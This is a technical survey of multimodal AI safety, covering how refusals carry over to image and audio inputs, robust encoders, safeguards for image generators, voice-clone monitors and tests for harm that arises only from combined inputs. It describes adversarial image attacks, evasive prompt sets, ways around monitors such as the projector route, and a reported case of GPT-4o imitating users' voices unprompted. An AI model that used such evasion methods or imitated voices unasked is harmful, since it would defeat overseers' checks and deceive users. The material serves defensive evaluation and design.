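The team converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, using text, pictures, video and speech alone and in combination, and tested eleven models on them. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8 percent of the requests that used one kind of input. The rate rose to 19.8 percent when text came with one other kind, and to 27.5 percent when it came with both sound and a picture or video. Qwen3-Omni's rate rose from 11.2 percent on the simplest inputs to 24.2 percent on the most complex. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate on the most complex inputs, at 11.3 percent, so newer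 versions are not necessarily safer.

Pan and colleagues also publish a single safety score that combines the rates of harmful answers and refusals. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.75 on the most complex inputs, but applying their formula to the rates they report gives about 0.64, so the rates are the better guide. The newest models in the comparison are from the Gemini 3 family, so an integrator that uses a later model, such as Qwen3.8-Omni, has to run the tests again.

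The most useful part of the work for an integrator is an experiment on what safety training carries over. The team trained copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model with weak safety, on different sets of safety examples. The table gives the harmful rate in percent.

| Safety examples added | Text | Picture and text | Sound and text | Picture, sound and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
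| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| Pictures with text (VLGuard) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| Pictures with text (SPA-VL) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on text examples reduced harm for every kind of input, but left far more harm when the input included pictures. Picture examples also reduced harm from sound inputs, although neither set of examples included sound. The training lowered the model's ordinary ability by one to two points. Three methods that correct the model while it runs, without training, did worse, and the best of them left harm rates of 33 to 36 percent on pictures and sound.

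VLGuard had an even larger effect in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it cut the 7B LLaVA model's unsafe answers from 61.5 percent to 2.0 or 0.2 percent, depending on when the training happened. Adding safety examples with pictures has the best evidence of the repairs so far, but the integrator has to be able to train the language model. An integrator that can't could send a caption instead of the photo, since captions preserved most refusals. In the traffic-light study, captions also did nearly as well as images on a related set of questions, but a caption of the windowsill photo might leave out which leaves had wilted.

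### Why robustness does carry across

An attacker can change a photo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter the encoder's output. Developers can train an encoder to resist such changes, and most of that resistance remains when they attach the encoder to a language model.

It survives because the change has only one way in. Let δ be a change that moves no colour value by more than a set limit, and suppose that for every such δ the encoder's output moves by at most η:

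‖*g*(*X* + δ) − *g*(*X*)‖ ≤ η

The projector multiplies the encoder's output by *W*, so a change of at most η in that output changes the language model's input by at most ‖*W*‖ · η, where ‖*W*‖ is the most that *W* can stretch any vector. If that product is small, the language model receives nearly the same input as before. The bound doesn't guarantee that refusals will work, because B trained them on text and the encoder supplies something else. Nobody has proved a useful η for encoders of this size, so developers train the encoder to keep η small and measure the result.

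There are two main ways to do the training. FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) briefly retrains CLIP so that an altered photo gets nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. The other method trains on altered images from the start, using web-scale data. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares the two inside LLaVA, using encoders of equal size. The strongest test allowed changes of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The caption score measures agreement with captions that people wrote, and the question score is the percentage correct.

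| Encoder | Captions, ordinary images | Captions, altered images | Questions, ordinary images | Questions, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Robust from the beginning | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with altered images in instruction training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

FARE lowers scores on ordinary questions by about 6 points, and the encoder trained from the beginning lowers them by less than 3. The drop is larger for reading text in pictures, where accuracy fell from 42.9 percent to 31.0 percent with FARE and to 39.0 percent with the other encoder. That would matter for D if users photograph plant labels.

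Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, report almost no loss in performance on ordinary images. Their LLaVA model scored 120.1 on captioning these images, compared with 121.7 with standard CLIP. On images altered by up to 4 steps, it scored 100.1, compared with 4.4. But their encoder is larger than the CLIP model in that comparison, and the extra size may hide part of the loss.

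An encoder that resists deliberate changes to an image may still handle bad weather poorly. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of artificial fog to photos. From the lightest fog to the heaviest, caption scores fell by 14 percent with standard CLIP, 84 percent with FARE and 57 percent with their own robust encoder.

Robust encoders reduce harmful output when someone has altered the image to provoke it. On 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, *Robust-LLaVA* reports 503 toxic answers with standard CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with its best encoder. Robust encoders improve refusals in general much less. In Yang and colleagues' seven tests, the FARE encoder alone lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4 to 43.9 percent. Adding the training penalty on the projector lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, so the two methods address partly different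 weaknesses.

The protection also has two limits that any contract for the encoder should state. First, it weakens as the change to the image gets larger. When Wang and colleagues tried to force LLaVA models to produce a chosen sentence, every attempt against FARE failed at 4 steps, but 65 percent succeeded at 16 steps, compared with 3.3 percent for their own most robust model. Second, every route from the image must go through a robust encoder. Some systems use two encoders to see more detail, and when the *Robust-LLaVA* team paired its encoder with standard CLIP, the caption score on altered images dropped from 93.2 to 18.1. D could lose the benefit in the same way by adding an ordinary encoder later.

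### When the language model needs retraining

FARE keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's, so an integrator can replace CLIP with it without changing the projector or language model. An encoder trained from scratch has different embeddings, so it needs a new projector, and in the published systems the language model also went through instruction tuning again.

Before doing that, an integrator can screen candidates with little computation. Malik, Naseer and Khan fitted a single matrix that maps a robust encoder's output onto CLIP's, then checked how well the mapped encoder still recognised altered images. Encoders trained on large collections of images with text passed this test and later did well inside LLaVA. Encoders trained only to classify images kept much less of their robustness, and one of them scored 54.3 on ordinary captions inside LLaVA, far below FARE.

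Retraining the language model on altered images can't make up for a fragile encoder. With standard CLIP, retraining cut the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness. A similar attempt by Wang and colleagues collapsed completely. With a robust encoder, retraining adds the modest gains shown in the table's last row. Malik and colleagues got their best results by keeping the encoder's weights fixed during this retraining.

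An integrator that can't change the encoder can add random noise to each incoming image. In the 2026 comparison, this raised standard CLIP to about the level of the robust models, even against an attacker who expected noise. The paper doesn't claim that the defence holds against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

### Testing the joint

D can test the connection between its encoder and language model with a fixed set of a few hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones on the same subjects. The test should use the exact versions of the encoder, projector and language model that D plans to release.

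1. Run the harmful requests as text on B's released model and on D's trained version. If D's version gives more harmful answers, D's training weakened the refusals.
2. On D's version, add a blank image to each request, then an unrelated photo, then a relevant one. A jump at the blank image means that the embeddings themselves are the problem. A jump only at the relevant photo means that its content matters.
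3. Replace the relevant photo with a caption, and replace the written request with a recording. The caption shows whether a text interface would be safer, and the recording tests the speech encoder. Then combine the recording with the photo, since that was the weakest case for most models in *Omni-SafetyBench*.
4. Ask a neutral question about each photo and recording, and compute the harmful rate among the requests that the model understood. Report how many it understood as well.
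5. Run the harmless requests in all the same forms. Otherwise a model that refuses everything with a picture would pass.
6. Show the model pairs of photos that differ in one hazard, with a factual question about each. If it gets the fact wrong, look at the encoder and projector. If it gets the fact right and the safety verdict wrong, look at the language model.
7. Measure accuracy on altered images with a published evaluation suite, then on ordinary ones, including dark or foggy photos and photos of text.

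Because each request appears in several forms, D should compare the forms request by request. Suppose that out of *n* = 500 requests, *b* = 40 get a harmful answer only with the blank image and *c* = 10 only as text. The image then adds (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √48.2 / 500 ≈ 1.4 points

The 95 percent range is therefore about 3 to 9 points, which is enough to show that the blank image does harm. If a model does the judging, people should check a sample of its decisions. Pan and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, which agreed with human judges about harmfulness on 89.6 percent of 500 answers. With that error rate, D shouldn't rely on automatic judging alone to confirm a harmful rate of 1 or 2 percent.

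## Checking the output side: generators and decoders driven by another model

A language model can refuse a request in writing, but if it writes a drawing instruction instead, its safety training has no further effect and the picture depends on the generator. In the windowsill example, C trained its generator separately from B's model, and the generator receives only a description. This arrangement is common. For instance, xAI's chatbot Grok has used a generator from Black Forest Labs to make pictures.

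A description that looks harmless can still produce a harmful picture. I2P, a widely used test set, contains 4,703 prompts that users wrote for image generators. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to judge the wording of these prompts and classed 13.9 percent as unsafe. When Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, ran the same prompts, two automatic detectors flagged 35.7 percent of the images. Even if every image from the unsafe prompts was flagged, another 21.8 percent of all the images were flagged despite coming from prompts that GPT-3.5 had passed. The detectors make mistakes too, but a gap this large means that D can't rely on B's model to judge what C's generator will produce.

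### How a prompt reaches the picture

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, an image network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture *z* twice, once with the prompt's embedding *c* and once without it. The generator then exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = ε(*z*) + η · [ε(*z*, *c*) − ε(*z*)]

where η is typically 7.5. The words affect the picture only through *c*, which the text encoder produces. A developer can therefore make the generator safer by changing the text encoder alone. The image network can still draw unsafe pictures, but fewer prompts will lead it to do so.

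A generator that uses a safety-trained language model as its text encoder doesn't inherit that model's refusals. In FLUX.2, the generator takes internal activations from Mistral's model instead of a written reply, so the model never produces text that could contain a refusal.

### Retraining the encoder

Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to give an unsafe sentence the embedding of a harmless one. Let *T*₀ be the original text encoder, *T* the retrained one, *t*\* an unsafe sentence and *t* the same sentence without the unsafe content. The training aims for

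*T*(*t*\*) ≈ *T*(*t*) ≈ *T*₀(*t*)

Poppi and colleagues trained the new encoder on 165,000 sets of four items: a photo, its caption, and an unsafe version of each, generated by other models. Part of the training removes unsafe content by moving the encodings of unsafe items towards those of their harmless partners. The other part keeps the encodings of harmless items close to the originals, so an integrator can use the new encoder with the existing image network without retraining anything else.

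On unsafe captions written in the same style as the training data, Safe-CLIP cut the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images that were unsafe from 26.2 to 3.6 percent. On I2P, whose prompts are written quite differently, the rate fell only from 35.7 to 22.2 percent. Image quality hardly changed. FID, the usual measure, compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), and it rose from 14.7 to 15.7. A rival method, SLD-Strong, which steers the image network away from a list of unsafe concepts during generation, lowered the I2P rate further, to 13.5 percent, but raised FID to 19.2.

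Combining SLD-Strong with Safe-CLIP doesn't always help. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 12.4 percent of images generated from I2P prompts were unsafe with SLD-Strong alone, and 16.6 percent were unsafe when Safe-CLIP was added. Integrators who combine safeguards therefore need to test them together.

Poppi and colleagues argue that Safe-CLIP's protection is harder to switch off than a filter, because nobody can disable it by deleting a line of code. But anyone who holds the generator's weights can swap the original CLIP encoder back in, since it is free to download and fits any generator that Safe-CLIP fits. The protection is more secure when C runs the generator on its own servers.

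Safe-CLIP also includes a retrained image encoder, which makes a vision-language model less likely to describe unsafe photos in unsafe terms. A monitor built on that encoder would work poorly, because the encoder is trained to represent unsafe pictures as if they were harmless.

### Changing the encoder or the image network

Safe-CLIP's training specifies where each unsafe prompt should go. *SafeText*, by Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), only moves unsafe prompts away from where they were. With τ as the original encoder and τₛ as the new one, it minimises

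average over safe prompts of ‖τₛ(*p*) − τ(*p*)‖ + λ · average over unsafe prompts of |cos(τₛ(*p*), τ(*p*))|

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts in place. The second turns the embeddings of unsafe prompts until they are at right angles to the originals. Hu and colleagues chose to turn the embeddings because their direction matters more than their length. In a test that moved the embeddings of unsafe prompts by a fixed distance, turning them removed 99.3 percent of the nudity in the pictures, while lengthening them removed 35.7 percent. The method doesn't specify what the picture should show instead, so a user whose harmless request resembles an unsafe one may get something unrelated.

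The team compared SafeText with six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of them are relevant to where the protection should go. ESD retrains the image network to treat an unsafe prompt as if there were no prompt. AdvUnlearn (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the same aim but retrains the text encoder, and it also trains against prompts designed to evade the protection. SafeGen also changes the image network. In the table, "nudity removed" is the percentage reduction in exposed body parts that a detector found. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different harmless pictures look before and after the change, with 0 meaning identical.

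| Method | Part changed | Nudity removed, ordinary unsafe prompts | Nudity removed, evasive prompts | Change to harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Image network | 80–87 | 68–85 | 0.50–0.51 |
| SafeGen | Image network | 89–98 | 95–99 | 0.58–0.62 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 89–97 | 93–100 | 0.51–0.67 |
| SafeText | Text encoder | 99 | 98–100 | 0.21–0.22 |

AdvUnlearn removed more nudity than ESD on every set of prompts, but it changed harmless pictures at least as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which network was changed, because AdvUnlearn also had extra training against evasion. SafeGen did about as well as AdvUnlearn while changing the image network, so changing the encoder isn't necessarily better. SafeText's advantage on harmless pictures probably comes from its first loss term, which penalises any change to a safe prompt's embedding. AdvUnlearn's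 training is instead designed to preserve the image network's noise estimates.

SafeText also worked on five other generators, where it removed 90 to nearly 100 percent of the nudity and changed harmless pictures by 0.13 to 0.34. Nudity was the only harmful content these tests measured, so they give D no evidence about violence or hateful imagery.

### Adding a learned instruction to every prompt

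A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and modify its input. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few learned embeddings to the end of every prompt. These work like a standing safety instruction, though they don't correspond to actual words.

To train the added embeddings, the team generated unsafe pictures and used an editing tool to make a safe version of each. They then adjusted each embedding to move the image network's noise estimates towards the safe version and away from the original. They also trained on harmless prompts and pictures, which limits the side effects. The team trained one embedding for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and used all four together.

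With the four embeddings, the average share of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 39.2 to 5.8 percent. A second automatic judge gave almost the same result. The share fell from 71.2 to 1.5 percent for sexual content, but only from 36.2 to 12.2 percent for political content. The match between harmless prompts and their pictures dropped slightly, from 26.5 to 26.0 on the standard score, and generation took no noticeable extra time. Yuan and colleagues write that PromptGuard preserved this match better than the other protections, but their results show three that did better.

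Protection against one category doesn't reliably cover another. The embedding trained on sexual content barely affected political prompts, which still produced unsafe pictures 33.2 percent of the time, but it reduced violent content more than the embedding trained on violence did. The original four embeddings cut the unsafe rate for self-harm, a fifth category added later, from 44.5 to 14.5 percent, and adding an embedding for self-harm lowered it to 10.3 percent.

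### Reading the encoder's summary

A monitor can also use the text encoder's output as its input. CLIP adds an end marker to each prompt, and the embedding at that position contains information from all the words before it. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeGuider* that these embeddings form separate clusters for harmless prompts and prompts designed to evade safety checks. They trained a small three-layer network on about 16,000 of these embeddings to give each prompt a safety score.

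SafeGuider flagged at least 94.5 percent of harmful cases (its catch rate) on every test set, including sets unlike its training data. It also flagged 0.15 percent of harmless cases (its false alarm rate) on one set of ordinary photo captions and 0.70 percent on another.

The false alarm rate will probably be higher on borderline prompts. Qi and colleagues count every I2P prompt as harmful, so flagging one always counts as a success. But in Poppi and colleagues' tests, only 24.8 percent of the pictures from I2P's sexual prompts were unsafe. A monitor that flags nearly all of these prompts also stops many pictures that would have been harmless.

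SafeGuider can search for words to drop from a flagged prompt, instead of blocking it, until the prompt scores as safe and its meaning is still close to the original. The user then gets a picture, but on I2P's sexual prompts this removed only 83 percent of the nudity. It also added about 12 seconds to the average processing time per prompt, on a setup that already took 65 seconds per picture. If D cares more about preventing harm than about always returning a picture, it should block flagged prompts.

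When attackers knew exactly how the monitor worked, at most 1.8 percent of their attempts got past it and produced an unsafe picture. Changing a prompt enough to pass the monitor usually made the picture harmless.

D can use this kind of monitor even though C runs the generator, by running its own copy of CLIP on each description before sending it to C. The monitor would then check CLIP's encoding of the description, which may differ from the one C's encoder produces, so D would have to measure the catch rate on pictures that C's generator returns. For its own image generation, OpenAI checks the finished picture as well as the request.

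### When a safeguard carries over

A safe text encoder can protect more than one generator. Write a generator as *G*(*E*(*p*)), where *E* is its text encoder and *G* is everything after it. Suppose a new encoder *E*′ gives an unsafe prompt *p*\* nearly the same embedding that the old one gave a harmless prompt *p*:

*E*′(*p*\*) ≈ *E*(*p*), so *G*(*E*′(*p*\*)) ≈ *G*(*E*(*p*))

This holds for any *G* that was built for *E* and whose output doesn't change sharply with small changes in the embedding. The picture is then about as safe as the one *G* would have produced from *p*. A generator built for a different encoder needs its own version of the safeguard.

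PromptGuard's results on sexual content fit this condition. The table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures.

| Generator | Text encoder | Learned embeddings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | Trained on this generator | 71.2 | 1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The same CLIP | Copied without changes | 71.7 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two encoders | Trained again | 51.0 | 23.5 |
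| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | Trained again | 45.0 | 21.5 |

The embeddings worked as well on version 1.5 as on the generator they came from. The method worked much less well on the last two generators, even after new training. The tests on those two used only the embedding for sexual content, while the tests on the first two generators used all four embeddings. This difference explains little of the gap, because the best single embedding left only 2.5 percent of the pictures unsafe on version 1.4.

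With two encoders, the generator becomes *G*(*E*₁(*p*), *E*₂(*p*)). If only *E*₁ is made safe, *E*₂ can still pass on the unsafe content. The same problem appeared on the input side, where an ordinary image encoder beside a robust one undid most of the protection. For FLUX.1, which has both a CLIP encoder and a T5 encoder, Qi and colleagues reused their existing monitor for CLIP and trained another for T5. The success rate of I2P's sexual prompts then fell from 64.6 to 6.4 percent, about the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

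None of these safeguards fits a pipeline such as NExT-GPT, where a projector's output replaces the text encoder's. Installing Safe-CLIP or SafeText there would have no effect. A SafeGuider-style monitor reads only the summary, which is reliable when the encoder computes it together with the rest of the embeddings from the same words. That assumption wouldn't hold with a projector. Qi and colleagues found that a harmless summary attached to the embeddings of a harmful prompt can pass the monitor. They dismiss the problem because no written prompt produces that combination, but a projector doesn't need a written prompt. D would have to train a monitor on everything the projector sends. D could also train the projector to imitate a safe encoder instead of the original, though these studies don't test that.

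### Why one notion of "unsafe" harms its neighbours

Some safeguards avoid training altogether. They take a list of unsafe phrases, find the main directions that their embeddings share, and remove those directions from every prompt. If the columns of *U* are the chosen directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, an embedding *x* becomes

*x*′ = *x* − *U* · *U*ᵀ · *x*

This works only if unsafe meanings share a small number of directions that harmless meanings don't use. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested both parts of that assumption with 30 unsafe phrases in each of seven categories, including violence, hate and self-harm.

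The categories had little in common. Their directions overlapped about as much as those of unrelated harmless topics, and far less than those of groups of dog breeds. Directions chosen from six categories covered the seventh poorly. By a standard measure of how many directions a set of embeddings effectively uses, the 210 phrases together used about 187, almost one per phrase.

Removing more directions covers more of the unsafe phrases but also damages nearby harmless ones, such as those about medical emergencies, combat sports and historical wars. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary harmless ones. It caught 94.5 percent of new unsafe phrases and wrongly flagged only 3.4 percent of ordinary harmless phrases, but 27.0 percent of the nearby harmless ones.

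An overall false alarm rate can hide this. Suppose 5 percent of the harmless picture requests that D receives are such neighbours, like a request for a sketch of how to bandage a cut from pruning shears. At those rates, the classifier would flag 0.05 × 27.0 + 0.95 × 3.4 ≈ 4.6 percent of harmless requests. The neighbours would account for about 29 percent of the false alarms, and more than a quarter of the people making these requests wouldn't get their picture.

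Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, uses pairs of phrases, one unsafe and one harmless but otherwise similar. For a prompt *x*, an unsafe phrase *u* and its harmless partner *b*, it computes

*m* = cos(*x*, *u*) − cos(*x*, *b*)

A positive *m* means the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrase. CALM combines these margins within each category and picks up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the prompt unchanged. Otherwise it moves only the word embeddings on the unsafe side of the boundary, each just far enough to cross it. It also corrects the image network during the first 30 percent of the steps.

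The table compares CALM with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts that produced nudity in each of three prompt sets designed to evade safeguards. The last column gives FID on ordinary captions. SAFREE removes the same unsafe directions from every prompt.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.5 |
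| ESD | 45.6 | 33.6 | 62.7 | 27.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 58.2 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 25.9 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.7 |

Safe-CLIP does poorly here, which fits its weaker results on I2P. It protects less well as prompts differ more from its training data. CALM does better on all three sets with almost no loss of quality, though it raises the time per picture from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds. The comparison leaves out SafeText, PromptGuard and SafeGuider, so it doesn't show which of the newer methods is best.

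Newer generators are harder to protect. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, CALM cut the success rate from 62.0 to 19.0 percent with OmniGen2, but only from 73.4 to 43.0 percent with FLUX.1. Park and colleagues describe CALM as one layer of protection rather than a complete defence.

CALM changes embeddings and noise estimates inside the generator, so only C could install it in the windowsill pipeline. D can still test the result by sending prompts to C's service, bypassing B's model. The test set should include unsafe prompts in every category D cares about, innocently worded prompts that have led other generators to draw unsafe pictures, and harmless prompts that resemble those in each category. D should report each group separately, since a good average can hide a category that the safeguard barely covers.

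### Generated voices

Speech adds a kind of harm that checking the transcript can't detect. If a product answers in a copy of someone's voice, the transcript is the same as it would be in an approved voice, so a monitor has to analyze the audio.

OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorised voice generation among the risks the company tested for. In rare cases, the model had imitated the user's voice without being asked. According to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and built a separate classifier that checks the audio for any other voice.

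GPT-Live-1 has replaced GPT-4o as the voice of ChatGPT, with a smaller version for free users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that can listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced a different voice model for developers, GPT-Realtime-2. The 2024 classifier's results are evidence only about GPT-4o, so an integrator should ask for results on the exact model it uses.

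The design of the pipeline affects how much this check matters. In a chain where the speech generator receives only text and the name of a preset voice, it never gets the user's recording and so can't copy the user's voice. In Qwen3-Omni, the speech generator also receives features of the incoming audio, so it may be able to. If D adds speech to its assistant with a similar design, it needs a monitor that compares short stretches of the output with the approved voices. The monitor has to run while the model is speaking, because by the time the reply is complete the user has already heard it.

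## Testing for harm that arises only from combinations

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. An image generator that has learned from pictures of pandas and pictures of green things has this ability if it can draw a green panda. Users rely on it whenever they ask for something new. It also makes combination harm possible, which is harm in a whole whose parts are each harmless alone.

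This affects D in two ways. C's generator may have learned the parts of a harmful picture from separate training pictures, so C can't rule out that picture by checking the training data one item at a time. A monitor can also recognise every part of a request or reply but miss what they mean together.

### How generators learn to combine

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied the ability to combine attributes using training pictures they fully controlled. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, which allows eight combinations. The team trained a small generator on 5,000 pictures from four of them: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute. The generator also learned to draw the four missing combinations. The small blue triangle, which is two changes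 away from any training combination, came later than the other three, which are one change away.

To score a picture, the team multiplied the probabilities that each attribute was right:

accuracy = *P*(shape) · *P*(colour) · *P*(size)

If each probability is 0.6, the product is only 0.22. If each is 0.9, it is 0.73. The ability to draw a new combination therefore stays low while the separate skills improve, and then rises quickly. A developer might find that an early version of a generator can't draw some harmful combination, but that the next version draws it well.

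Okawa and colleagues caution that results from such simple pictures don't transfer directly to large generators. Later work supports part of the account. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds, on both artificial and real data, that generators learn local patterns first and produce coherent new wholes only as they see more data. But *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds that, in controlled scenes, the ability to combine collapsed as more combinations were withheld from training. A developer could in principle withhold combinations to keep a generator from making harmful ones, but the generator would probably lose the ability to make many harmless ones too.

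Large image generators produce harm that arises only from combinations. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on prompts that each combined two harmless concepts into a harmful picture. The table gives results for five of the generators, as percentages of prompts. They tested GPT-image-2 on fewer prompts than the others.

| Generator | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harmful picture | Avoided it when both concepts appeared |
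|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 14.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.8 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks the safest in the middle column mainly because it often failed to draw what the prompt described. It drew both concepts in 48.6 percent of its pictures, and 85.3 percent of those were harmful, so 41.5 percent of all its pictures were harmful. A test of a generator should therefore include the last column as well.

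FLUX.1's result partly reflects how the team chose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1 had already drawn the intended concepts from it and people had confirmed the result, so a rate near zero was almost certain. The other generators' rates are better evidence because those generators weren't used to select the prompts. Still, none of the rates estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were already known to produce harmful pictures with a capable generator.

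Zhang and colleagues also tested existing safeguards. Safety filters missed many of the harmful pictures, and detectors trained on these combinations did worse on pairs of concepts that were not in their training data.

### Monitors that see the parts and miss the whole

The best evidence on the second consequence comes from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), in which people rated 8,187 pairs of pictures and texts. They rated each picture, each text and each pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, as a history lesson might. Only 17 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings occurred. The missing combinations included every one in which the text was unsafe but the pair was safe.

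When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models labelled the pair correctly about 90 percent of the time. When the picture and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, their accuracy was between 20 and 55 percent. Choosing among the three labels at random would give 33 percent, so some models did worse than chance because they so often labelled a pair safe when its picture and text were each safe.

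In 34 percent of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both the picture and the text correctly. Better recognition of the parts wouldn't fix those errors. Palaskar and colleagues also told the models to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy over the whole collection from 51.3 to 56.5 percent, but Gemini 2.5's fell slightly, from 65.4 to 64.1.

A smaller study, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), looked at what models do with a risk they have missed. It found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3 percent of requests when the harm was in the text, but to only 53.3 percent when it was in the picture. The researchers then read 200 unsafe answers, half to requests with an unsafe picture and half to requests from SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"),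 a test set in which the picture and the text are each safe on their own.

In 37 percent of these failures, the answer ignored the risky item in the picture, and in 63 percent it dealt with the item but didn't treat it as a safety matter. Xiao and colleagues report these figures for both halves together, so the proportions may differ for SIUO alone. The larger group resembles the traffic-light cases, so a monitor that describes photos accurately may still miss harm that arises only from a combination.

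### Why developers have to build the cases

Ordinary safety data contains very little combination harm. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched about 80,000 picture-text pairs from SPA-VL, one of the safety datasets used in training that sharply reduced MiniCPM-o's harmful answers to pictures. Automatic filters removed every pair whose picture or text was harmful by itself, which left 40 pairs, or about one in 2,000. Training on such a dataset can therefore improve a model a great deal while teaching it almost nothing about harm that arises only when a picture and a text are combined.

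The team had to make most of its cases. It reworked existing examples so that neither part was harmful alone, and used a model to write new scenes about everyday dangers, such as household chemicals. People checked the results. The set has 1,087 pairs that test safety. The best of 16 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, responded safely to 70.3 percent of them, and Gemini 3 Pro to 66.6 percent. The team kept reworked examples only if an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered them badly, so the set is harder than a random sample would be.

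*CSR-Bench* also includes a control useful to D. For each pair, a model rewrote the picture and the question as one sentence with the same meaning. Of 13 models tested both ways, 12 did worse with the picture, but the average difference in safe responses was only about 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safe responses 54.9 percent of the time with pictures and 63.2 percent with text alone. Replacing a photo with a caption preserved most refusals of openly harmful requests, but it will help much less with combination harm, because models often miss the danger even when one sentence contains all of it.

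### Holding the harm fixed and changing the form

A benchmark can show that one kind of request is riskier than another only if the requests aim at similar harms. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a harmful element, had a model place it in an ordinary setting, and then wrote several requests for that scene. One used only words to ask for the picture, one asked for an edit to a harmless picture, one asked the model to combine two harmless pictures, and one built up to the scene over several turns. The full set has 6,802 cases, including some that ask for text instead of images.

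The table gives the percentage of outputs that a panel of three models judged harmful. The panel's severity ratings agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from words | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| Edits over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 |

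GPT-5 was most vulnerable when combining images. Gemini 2.5 was most vulnerable over several turns, and combining images was no riskier for it than generating them from text. OmniGen2, an open model, showed the opposite pattern from GPT-5. It may be worse at combining and editing images, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was at drawing two concepts at once, but these rates don't show whether it was unable to produce harmful images or more cautious about doing so.

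Lee and colleagues conclude that models are less safe when they produce pictures than when they produce text. GPT-5 did produce harmful output much less often for text, at rates between 5.5 and 12.7 percent. But the text and picture requests covered different sets of harms, and "Gemini 2.5" was one model for pictures and another for text. The comparison between kinds of picture request is better controlled.

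One finding is that when GPT-5 refused to write something harmful, the refusal usually came from the model itself, but when GPT-5 or Gemini refused to make a picture, the refusal always came from the system around the model, which blocked the request or the result. In D's assistant too, any refusal to draw a picture requested by B's model must come from checks that C or D puts around the generator.

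### A detector trained on harmless controls

Several harmless pictures can also suggest something harmful when viewed together. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 1,434 such sets, covering seven kinds of harm. They took a harmful scene, split its clues across separate pictures, and had people check that each picture was harmless alone and that the set as a whole was harmful. To measure false alarms, they matched these with an equal number of sets that were also harmless as a whole.

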